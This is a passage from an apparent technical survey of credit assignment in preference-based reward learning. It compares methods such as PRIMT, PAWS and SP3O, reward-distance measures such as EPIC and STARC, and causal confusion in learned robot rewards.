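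The two direct tests against uniform shares differ on whether that baseline beats the end score. On helpful answers, Chan and colleagues found uniform shares well ahead, at 6.44 against 5.78, while Cao and colleagues found them well behind, at 6.17 against 6.93. On positive reviews, each team's ranking was reversed. Cao and colleagues used the earlier paper's code for these two tasks, so the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A method that learns quickly can have a high average score over training but a lower final score than its rivals, so uniform shares could have sped up early learning on the answers and still led to a worse final policy.

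SCAR beat uniform shares by 1.1 to 2.7 points of reward-model score, the largest lead over uniform shares in either paper. Both teams used language-model judges to compare their methods with standard training, but not with uniform shares.

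## How close the learned reward comes to the true one

Most experiments with uneven credit evaluate the learned reward indirectly, by how well an agent performs after training on it. The agent's performance doesn't show whether the right steps got the credit. There are four common measures of a learned reward, and a reward can score well on one and badly on another.

Policy return is the true reward that an agent collects after training on the learned one. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the learned reward gives the preferred segment the higher total. Step-by-step agreement is how closely the learned reward matches the true reward at each step. It can be measured with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the learned reward is no more accurate than always predicting the average true reward, and negative if it is less accurate. Policy-invariant distances ignore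 differences that cannot change which policies are best, such as potential-based shaping. The best known is EPIC, which runs from 0 (equivalent) to 1.

For example, suppose that at every step an agent chooses one of four rooms, A to D, and earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 for the room it enters. It can also stay where it is and collect that room's reward again. The table scores four learned rewards, using comparisons between single random moves. (This example and the other small calculations in this section are new, except where the text names a source.)

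| Learned reward | Policy return (% of best) | Held-out accuracy | R² | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 1, 2 (order of B, C and D reversed) | 100 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.63 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 (no label ever covered D) | 0 | 100% | −2.2, or 1 without D | 0.77, or 0 without D |
| 3, 3.2, 1, 0 (B slightly overrated) | 67 | 83% | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 for the room it leaves, not the one it enters | 100 | 50% | −1 | 0 |

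The first reward works only while room A is open. If A closes, the agent goes to D, the worst room. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-state version of this example to show that a reward can be bad even when the policy it produces is good. The last reward gives the right amounts one step late, so its R² is poor, but the agent still learns to stay in A. The third has the best R² over all four rooms, yet it reduces the agent's return by a third.

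### EPIC and STARC

EPIC compares two rewards in two stages. It first rewrites each reward R in a standard form that removes shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and S, A and S′ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. If shaping raises the reward for entering a state and lowers the reward for leaving it, the added terms cancel the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

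Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret, meaning the true return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward. The regret is at most 16K · ‖R‖ · D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the best policies make. The limit is loose, because if every true reward is +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ), and the theorem adds nothing once the distance exceeds 0.125. A large distance doesn't imply a large regret either. If actions have no effect on what happens next, all policies can earn the same true return, however wrong the learned reward is.

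EPIC ignores constant shifts in the reward unless its coverage distribution includes steps after the episode ends, with their reward set to zero. These shifts matter when the agent can end an episode early.

The standard form also requires values of the learned reward for random combinations of states and actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that many of these combinations lie outside the reward network's training data, where its output is unreliable. EPIC's proof that shaping has no effect also assumes that the reward can depend on the next state, so it does not cover rewards that depend only on the current state and action. In a corridor where a robot moves one place at a time, the standard form removes only part of a shaping term written as a function of state and action.

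*STARC* (2023) proves that every distance built like EPIC is unsound, which roughly means that a small distance need not imply a small regret relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose the true reward is +1 for pressing the right button and −1 for the left, and the learned reward has these reversed. Both also add +100 or −100 depending on a coin flip after the press. The coin flip averages out to zero for every policy, but it dominates the correlation between the rewards, so their EPIC distance is only 0.01 even though their best policies are opposite. The regret bound still holds, because the coin flip also makes ‖R‖ about 100. STARC distances avoid this problem by using the environment's actual transition probabilities to put both rewards in a standard form, then scaling them to the same size before comparing them.

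### Good policies from wrong rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much the reward matters on common offline benchmarks. They replaced every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual. With the algorithm they report in most detail, policies trained on the average reward earned a higher return than those trained on the true reward on six of the 17 datasets. On a medium-quality hopping dataset, for example, the return was 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average and 964 with zero.

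Without the true reward, performance fell by at least 20% of the gap between the true reward and the worst uninformative baseline on only five datasets. These were two mazes, a traffic simulation, random behaviour of a running robot and one kitchen task, and the researchers used them for their main tests. In the larger maze, the policy scored 134.6 with the true reward and at most 34.5 with constant or zero rewards, which was below the score of a random policy. Imitation is enough when the recordings come from an expert, and Shin and colleagues show that their algorithm reduces to imitation when all rewards are zero. But a policy trained on random recordings, or on recordings that cover many goals, needs a reward to pick out the useful parts.

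Li (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies could perform well and safely even when trained on the true reward with its sign reversed. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions missing from the data, which gives the agent an incentive to stay within the data. If the data mostly show a robot keeping its balance, staying within them means keeping its balance, whatever the reward. Li also proved that this incentive leads to a near-optimal policy when the data meet certain conditions.

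High returns on such datasets are therefore weak evidence that a method divides credit well. A simple control is to add zero and constant rewards to the comparison.

Online agents are known to be more sensitive to the reward, but training the reward and the policy together creates a different problem. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a learned reward can work for the policy that trained alongside it and then fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed could depend on the reward model's design and the behaviour in its training data. Verma and Metcalf's score for Hindsight PRIOR comes from the agent that trained alongside the reward, so it cannot show whether the reward would fail in this way.

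Training new policies on the finished reward is a more direct test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who repair a hand-written reward using comparisons, did this with different random seeds and found that it worked reliably. Training for longer gave the same or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually got worse on a task of giving insulin to a patient.

A wrong reward can also happen to work in a new setting. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network for a grid game that closely matched the true reward in training but computed something different. Adding a second goal block distorted the network's outputs, but the resulting policy was still good.

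### Accurate predictions and misled policies

Held-out accuracy can also be misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained policies on the learned and true rewards, with three seeds each.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
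|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the poor policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the good policy did, for example 45 against 3 on the reaching task, so training itself didn't fail. The policy had found behaviour that scored well under the learned reward and was rare or absent in the labelled data.

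In the feeding task, the spoon approaches the person's mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The network therefore learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which gives an even higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm's speed correlated slightly with the reward in the data, and the policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning very fast.

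Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network relies on a feature that correlates with the true cause of the preference. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. When errors were added to the labels, accuracy often stayed high while performance collapsed, and one model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

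They also measured EPIC distances, and the result depended on the coverage. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from error-free labels when measured on the states and actions from reward learning, but further away when measured on the states and actions that the policies visited. The reward learned without data from room D has the same problem. EPIC scores for methods of uneven credit should therefore be reported with their coverage, which should preferably include the behaviour of the trained policy.

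Causal confusion is a separate problem from temporal credit assignment. A method could find exactly the right moment, such as the spoon reaching the mouth, and still attach the reward to the wrong feature of that moment. Concentrating credit on a few steps may make this worse, since many features of a single step could explain the judgment and there are fewer examples to tell them apart. Tien and colleagues found something similar for the scratching task, where the policy succeeded far more often when the inputs included a direct signal that a scratch had occurred, although the other inputs already contained all the information needed to infer this.

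Later work has tried to add information about what causes a preference. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same failure in the offline setting. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short written reason to each comparison. Suppose a labeller always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The labels alone can't show whether size or colour matters, but a reason such as "because it picks up the large box" can show that size does.

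ReCouPLe turns the stated reason for a preference into a vector and splits each segment's representation into a part along that vector and a part perpendicular to it. The Bradley–Terry loss then trains the reward to predict the choice from the first part. On tests that break the correlation, such as swapping the colours, the reward's accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. On new tasks, policies trained on the reward did up to twice as well. Because a segment's representation is the sum of its steps' representations, the method can identify which feature mattered but not at which steps.

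### PRIMT compares rewards step by step

*PRIMT* is one of the few papers on preference methods to check the learned reward against the true one at each step. Its method uses a language model to create new comparisons that isolate individual steps, rather than using importance weights. When one segment is clearly preferred, GPT-4o identifies the steps in it that seem decisive and makes one of them worse, for example by adding a short hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. It may smooth two or three neighbouring steps to keep the motion plausible, and leaves the rest unchanged. The method keeps the edited segment only if the edit is small and the language model judges the new version worse than the original.

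PRIMT then adds a causal loss to the usual preference loss:

L = Σ over edited steps of log(1 + exp(r′ₜ − rₜ)) + Σ over other steps of (rₜ − r′ₜ)²,

where rₜ is the learned reward for step t of the original and r′ₜ the reward for the same step of the edited copy. The first sum pushes the original's reward above the copy's at the edited steps. The second keeps the rewards equal everywhere else.

With a Markovian reward, unedited steps get the same reward in both versions because their states and actions are the same, so they cancel when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts the returns. The ordinary loss therefore already puts all the credit on the edited steps. With only one edited step, the first sum is the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair, so it only gives the pair more weight. With several edited steps, it adds a constraint. Suppose the original has rewards of 1 and 1 at two edited steps, and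 the copy has 0 and 1.5. The original has the higher total, which satisfies the preference loss, but the causal loss also pushes up the original's reward on the second step.

The edited copy also omits the later effects of an edit. A fumbled grasp might cause the robot to drop the cube ten steps later, but the copy continues as though the grasp had worked. The language model's edits therefore determine which timesteps get credit, and the accuracy of the learned reward is limited by how well they do so.

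The researchers recorded the learned and true rewards on the same trajectories, normalised both and plotted them. PRIMT's curve followed the progress of the task, while the other versions' curves were noisy or varied widely. The table gives R² for five tasks. The baseline, RL-VLM-F, learns from a vision-language model's judgments of images and uses no edited copies.

| Task | PRIMT | Without the causal loss | Without edited copies | RL-VLM-F |
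|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 | −4.72 |

The full method has the highest R² on all five tasks. Adding edited copies without the causal loss improved the fit on three tasks but worsened it on the other two, picking up an object and opening a door. It is surprising that the causal loss matters so much if it largely repeats the preference loss. Edits that span several steps and the extra weight on the edited pairs may each explain part of this.

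The gap between PRIMT and RL-VLM-F has other causes too. PRIMT's labels agree with the true reward more often because it combines judgments of images and text, and the two methods use different reward networks. The versions of PRIMT without edited copies or the causal loss are better controls than RL-VLM-F. The table does not include a standard reward model trained on correct scripted labels, which would show how much faithfulness the edits add when the labels are correct.

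Removing either the edited copies or the causal loss also clearly lowered the policies' final performance on the door and object-picking tasks, tested with five seeds. PRIMT starts training with example behaviour written by the language model. Removing these examples slowed early learning, but the final policy was about as good, so the improvement in credit seems to matter more for the final policy than for the speed of early learning. Agents trained on the true reward still did best on all eight tasks.

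### What scripted labels can show

In most of the robot experiments, a scripted labeller sums the true rewards of all steps with equal weight, so equal weights are the correct model of the labeller. Gains from uneven weights therefore show only that a biased model of the labeller helps when labels are few, not that the weights match human judgment.

Scripted labels could test the weights if the labeller weighted timesteps unevenly. *B-Pref* includes a milder version of the myopic labeller, with a factor of 0.99 per step instead of 0.9, so the first step of a 50-step segment counts 0.61 times as much as the last. An experimenter could give a reward model the same weights as the labeller, equal weights, or weights from a world model's attention. If the labeller's weights worked better than equal weights, and the attention weights worked nearly as well as the labeller's, it would be worth trying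 attention weights with human labels.

Weights may also not be the right way to describe how people judge segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence for Knox and colleagues' view that people judge partial segments by the quality of the decisions in them. If so, learning from people would ideally produce the optimal advantage, and even that would score badly in a step-by-step comparison with the true reward. The optimal advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, averaged over possible next states. STARC distances ignore both the shaping and the averaging, so they suit human labels better than R² does.

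Few tests of uneven credit in robot tasks use human labels. The one by Gao and colleagues did not include the standard model for comparison. Hindsight Preference Learning beat the standard model with human labels, but it does not weight steps. The language-model experiments have no human scores for individual tokens, so the share of credit each token receives cannot be checked against them.

The standard model can also do well with human labels. Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach an agent to reach a goal in the larger maze. The best version trained on their labels scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. All six also taught the agent to circle an open maze. These tasks are easy for the evenly weighted model, since a position close to the goal is good whenever it occurs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses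 scripted labels in its main experiments. It uses crowd-sourced labels only in a side test, and suggests that differences between labellers may have made those preferences harder to model.

A non-exhaustive search found no EPIC or STARC distances for Hindsight PRIOR, Search-Based Preference Weighting or any other method that redistributes credit within segments. The closest measurement is Verma and Metcalf's 2022 grid test, which compared returns under the learned and true rewards. According to Gleave and colleagues, shaping can change one measure of this type, the correlation between episode returns.

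## Experiments that leave the judgment on the whole segment

Every method so far changes how a judgment on a segment becomes credit for its steps. Taranovic and colleagues instead attribute the problem to a mismatch between how the reward model is trained and how it is used. A model fitted to segment totals can rank segments well even when its values for single steps are wrong, because training does not penalize errors that cancel within a total. Policy learning then usually relies on those single-step values, where the errors no longer cancel. The group's method, PAWS (short for "preference learning with advantage-weighted segments"), uses only segment totals, both to fit the model and to train the policy. SP3O, a method from August 2026, has no reward model.

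### From segment scores to a policy

PAWS begins with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A network estimates an advantage for each step, and the loss compares the sums A(τ) over the two segments, where τ stands for a segment. The method then looks for a new distribution p over the recorded segments that has the highest average advantage without straying too far from the original distribution p_D:

maximise the average of A(τ) under p, subject to KL(p ‖ p_D) ≤ ε.

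Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε is the limit on it. The solution, which comes from a 2010 method called relative entropy policy search, is

p*(τ) ∝ p_D(τ) · exp(A(τ)/λ),

where a tighter limit ε means a larger λ. Finally, the policy π imitates the recorded actions, and every action counts in proportion to its segment's factor:

maximise Σ over segments of exp(A(τ)/λ) · Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

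The procedure needs no new behaviour from the agent and no Q-values.

The value of λ decides how selective the imitation is. A useful summary is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w², with w = exp(A(τ)/λ).

Suppose five segments have total advantages of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. With λ = 10 the effective sample size is 4.9, so the policy imitates all five almost equally. With λ = 1 it is 2.1. With λ = 0.25 it is 1.04, so the policy imitates almost only the best segment. The experimenter chooses a target effective sample size, such as 10% of the data, and a search finds the λ that produces it. Taranovic and colleagues consider this easier than choosing ε, because a good value of ε depends on the number of action dimensions and the size of the dataset.

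The best target still depends on the number of labels. In tests on three tasks, 10% worked best with 500 labels, but a much larger share worked best with 50. The main experiments nonetheless use 10% for all robot-arm tasks at both label counts, which probably reduces PAWS's performance somewhat with 50 labels.

### One weight for every action in a segment

The shared weight gives every timestep in a segment equal credit, but in the policy rather than the reward. Good and bad actions from the same segment can still be distinguished, because the same state appears in several segments.

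For example, a state might have two actions, g with an advantage of 1 and b with an advantage of 0. Each occurs in two segments, and the other steps add +1 in one segment and −1 in the other. The segment totals are then 2 and 0 for g, and 1 and −1 for b. With λ = 1, the segment weights are 7.39 and 1.00 for g, and 2.72 and 0.37 for b. One segment with b gets more weight than one with g, but the summed weights are 8.39 for g and 3.09 for b, so a flexible enough policy chooses g with probability 0.73. Weighting each action by its own advantage, with the same λ, would give the same probability. This holds in general when the other steps are unrelated to the choice of action, since their contribution then has the same average for both actions.

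The method goes wrong when the quality of a step is related to the quality of the rest of its segment. Suppose one operator grips an object well but always drops it later, and another has a clumsier grip but carries the object safely. The better grip occurs only in segments with low totals, so the policy learns the clumsier one. Accurate values for single steps would avoid this mistake.

Long segments of mixed quality also weaken the signal. If the totals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an effective sample size of 10% requires λ = σ/1.52. Now compare two datasets with segments of 64 steps, which is the length in the main PAWS experiments. If all the steps in a segment are equally good, a segment whose steps are one standard deviation better than average gets 4.6 times the weight of an average one. If the quality of each step is independent of the others, σ is only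 8 times the standard deviation of a single step, and an action that is one standard deviation better than another gains only 21% more weight on average. (These figures come from a new calculation, not from the paper.)

Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their data come from four policies of different quality, so a segment tends to be good or bad throughout. They argue that this resembles recordings by human operators of differing skill. They also argue that single-step weights would probably do better on data made by adding random noise to an expert's actions, as in some earlier work, but they did not test this.

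### Results with 50 and 500 labels

The main experiments cover ten MetaWorld tasks and four locomotion tasks, with ten seeds each. For each task, the researchers trained a policy with SAC and collected equal amounts of data from four of its saved versions. On the peg insertion task, for example, these versions succeeded in 4%, 33%, 86% and 97% of attempts. The best version also supplied the labels. In each comparison, the winner was the segment whose actions had the higher log probability under that version, which under SAC corresponds to a higher advantage. The labels therefore match the PAWS model's assumption about how preferences are formed, unlike the labels in most other experiments, which are based on summed rewards.

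The table gives average success rates in per cent on the ten MetaWorld tasks. Behaviour cloning imitates all the recorded actions and ignores the preferences. P-IQL learns a per-step score from the preferences and runs IQL on it. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the policy directly on the preferences.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
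| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| IPL | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| PAWS, plain network | 50.8 | 78.3 |

With 500 labels, one of the two PAWS versions had the highest success rate on seven tasks and tied on an eighth. With 50 labels, PAWS led Preference Transformer by at most 1.5 points and trailed the best baseline on four tasks. Each figure is the peak of a smoothed learning curve rather than the performance at the end of training, which favors methods whose performance fluctuates.

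On the locomotion tasks, the better PAWS version beat every baseline at both budgets. The paper claims both versions did, but it reports that on HalfCheetah with 50 labels, the plain-network version earned 810, less than P-IQL's 1,029.

Ten people who were not authors also labelled 50 pairs each on two tasks. On door opening, PAWS with a plain network succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for behaviour cloning. On button pressing, the two versions of PAWS reached 56% and 57%, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer, a difference well within the margin of error.

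### The same model, asked about segments or steps

The important experiment for the diagnosis keeps the learned advantage model fixed and changes only how the policy uses it. One version weights each action by its segment's total advantage, as PAWS does, and the other weights it by the advantage of that single step.

| Labels | Advantage network | Success with segment weights (%) | Success with step weights (%) |
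|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Plain | 51 | 40 |
| 50 | Transformer | 52 | 44 |
| 500 | Plain | 78 | 67 |
| 500 | Transformer | 78 | 63 |

Segment weights perform better by 8 to 15 points. With 500 labels and the transformer, the success rate on door opening fell from 96% to 64% when the policy used single steps. Lever pulling was the exception, with almost no difference.

Taranovic and colleagues attribute this to a distribution shift, in which the model faces inputs unlike those in its training. This is true of the transformer, because its value for a step depends on the rest of the segment. But the plain network receives one state and action at a time in both training and use, so its inputs don't change, and it still loses 11 points. That drop must come from step values that are wrong in ways that don't show up in the segment totals, which is the original ambiguity of credit rather than a separate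 problem.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, a single step's advantage is far smaller than a sum over 64 steps, so step weights need their own λ, and the published procedure for choosing λ covers only segment weights. Second, P-IQL and Preference Transformer also train their policies on per-step values, and they reached 70.7% and 73.5%, above both step-weighted versions. PAWS leads the best method that uses single steps by about 5 points.

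Another experiment varied the length of the segments. The two kinds of weighting are identical for one-step segments. As segments grew, performance with step weights fell steeply up to a length of about 16 and stayed low, while performance with segment weights was much more stable. In another test, the researchers trained the transformer once, on 64-step segments, and shortened only the stretches over which the policy update added up its values. Success fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8.

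Cancelling errors would produce this pattern, but there may be a simpler explanation, because a longer stretch of behaviour makes it easier to tell which of the four policies produced it. A method that finds and imitates the best policy's recordings needs no credit assignment. Repeating the test on segments that splice together behaviour from different policies would separate the two explanations.

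To check credit within segments, the researchers also ranked the actions in each segment by their probability under the learned policy and compared this with the expert policy's ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with step weights, and segment weights did better on nine of the ten tasks. So a policy trained with one weight per segment recovers some differences between steps, as the example with g and b suggests it should. But the correlation is weak, and on lever pulling it was negative.

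### SP3O: no reward model

*SP3O* trains a policy directly on the estimated gap between two segments' returns. Its model of the labeller adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each segment of L steps counts for

R(τ) + γ^(L−1) · Q̂(last step),

where R(τ) is the discounted reward before the last step and Q̂ is the labeller's guess at what the policy will earn from the last step onwards. This captures something that a plain sum leaves out. If two robots spend a clip at the same average distance from a goal, but one is approaching and the other moving away, people will prefer the first. The labeller only has to extrapolate the policy in the clip, whereas judging by the optimal advantage requires knowing how the best policy would behave.

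In each round the current policy produces some complete runs, and the algorithm cuts them into segments and pairs them at random. The share of answers in favour of the first segment gives the estimated gap D. The loss then multiplies D by the probability of the first segment under the new policy relative to the old one, and limits the change as PPO does. At the start of a round, the update for a pair is

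D · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

summed over the first segment, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The algorithm also uses each pair in reverse order, with −D. Every action in a segment thus gets the same signal, as in PAWS.

*SP3O* proves that, with uniform credit, the average update points in the direction that raises the return of the whole task if the labeller's guesses about the future are accurate and the segments come from the current policy. An action also gets credit for rewards earlier in its segment, but it could not have influenced them, so this credit averages out and only adds noise. In practice the policy changes several times before the algorithm collects new segments, so the segments match the current policy only approximately.

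The researchers tested SP3O on three simulated robots, with 100 seeds per setting. They compared it with three other methods without reward models: Online DPO and P3O, which compare complete runs, and ZPG, which compares the behaviour of slightly altered policies. As the runs became longer, SP3O improved on Ant and Swimmer and performed about the same on HalfCheetah. On the longest runs, at least one of its three segment lengths beat all the other methods on every robot. In a separate test on HalfCheetah with 4,000 seeds, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the labeller could view.

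SP3O showed the labeller as many steps per round as Online DPO and P3O did, but got more answers because its segments were shorter. With runs of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, SP3O compared 900 pairs of segments per round, while Online DPO and P3O compared 45 pairs of complete runs. ZPG compared only 25 pairs of complete runs, so its labeller saw fewer steps. The scripted labeller answered 50 times per pair, which gave SP3O 4.5 million answers over 100 rounds, compared with at most 10,000 in Verma and Metcalf's experiments. The labeller also had an unrealistic advantage, because for Q̂ it used the rewards that the agent actually collected after the segment, which a person would have to guess.

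A language-model test had no such term. It trained a 6-billion-parameter model to write less toxic text, using a classifier that compared either single sentences or complete continuations. For the same drift from the original model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO and about as much as P3O. With longer continuations, SP3O learned faster while the other two slowed down. This is plausible for toxicity, since a sentence can usually be toxic regardless of the sentences around it.

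### The case for keeping a per-step reward

Neither paper includes Hindsight PRIOR or Search-Based Preference Weighting among its baselines. Taranovic and colleagues exclude Hindsight PRIOR because it learns online and needs much more data, and Hindsight Preference Learning because it depends on a large unlabelled dataset. Their closest baseline is Preference Transformer, which weights steps unevenly but also lets rewards depend on history. SP3O's experiments include no method with a reward model. There is therefore no direct evidence that leaving the judgment on the whole segment works better than dividing it well across timesteps.

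Methods that divide the judgment also produce a reusable Markovian reward, which segment updates do not. This reward can label any recording, as in the offline experiments of Gao, Fang and colleagues. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it, and researchers can plot it to look for mistakes. SP3O has no such reward to reuse and, as its paper acknowledges, needs preference answers throughout training. PAWS lies in between, because its advantage model can score new segments but its values for single steps are unreliable.

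How useful the reuse is depends on whether the reward is right. Tien and colleagues tried to repair a misleading reward by collecting new labels on the behaviour of the policy trained on it, then refining both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds of this, the reward's error on held-out comparisons was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

Errors at single steps can also cause an algorithm that combines parts of different recordings to choose the wrong route. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with six states. One recording goes from state 1 through 4 to 6, and another from 2 through 4 to 5. If the learned reward for moving from 4 to 5 is 3 instead of 2, a value-based algorithm chooses the route from 1 through 4 to 5, which no recording contains. The best route, from 1 through 3 to 5, is in the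 data.

The method in that paper, DTR, keeps the per-step reward but limits its influence. Its policy imitates recorded actions, given the total learned reward that followed them, and a second term, whose weight rises during training, favours actions with high Q-values. On nine locomotion datasets with labels from crowd workers, DTR's average score was 82.9, against 67.5 for the imitation alone and 73.3 for IQL on a learned reward. On six robot-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49.1, imitation alone 41.3 and IQL 38.1, although imitation alone was better on both pen-turning datasets. The datasets come from D4RL, where even wrong rewards can produce good policies, so the gain may come more from the imitation than from the reward. Adding single-step values to imitation still helped on average.

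Theoretical results support per-step rewards more than the PAWS diagnosis suggests. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed an offline algorithm that fits a reward for each step to one noisy total per run. It then trains the policy pessimistically, using a value function that fits the data but is unfavourable to the policy. If the data cover what the best policy does and the reward model can represent the true reward, the algorithm gets within ε of the best return with about H⁴/ε² runs, where H is the number of steps in a run. No algorithm can do better in general. With a reward label on every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε² runs, so hiding the individual rewards raises the number of runs needed by a factor of H.

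For runs of 50 steps, that means about 50 times as many runs, ignoring constants, but each run needs one label instead of 50. If an algorithm can reach the lower bound for step labels, the total number of labels is about the same in both cases.

Ren and Xie extend the upper bound to Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete runs, with the same leading dependence on H apart from constants that depend on the comparison model. Those constants could be large for long runs, because Du and colleagues found that learning from yes-or-no feedback on segments gets exponentially harder as segments get longer. The bound also requires coverage, which a few hundred labelled pairs, as in the PAWS experiments, are unlikely to provide for a neural network.

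The result also depends on the judgment being a sum. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that any offline algorithm may need a number of runs that grows as 2^H, even when the environment has no randomness. A robot task that fails after a single mistake comes close to this case. The bound applies to every way of learning from the labels, including methods that keep the judgment on the whole run.

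Taranovic and colleagues also suggest moving beyond uniform credit as a next step for PAWS, by learning to adjust the weights within each segment, for example through attention.
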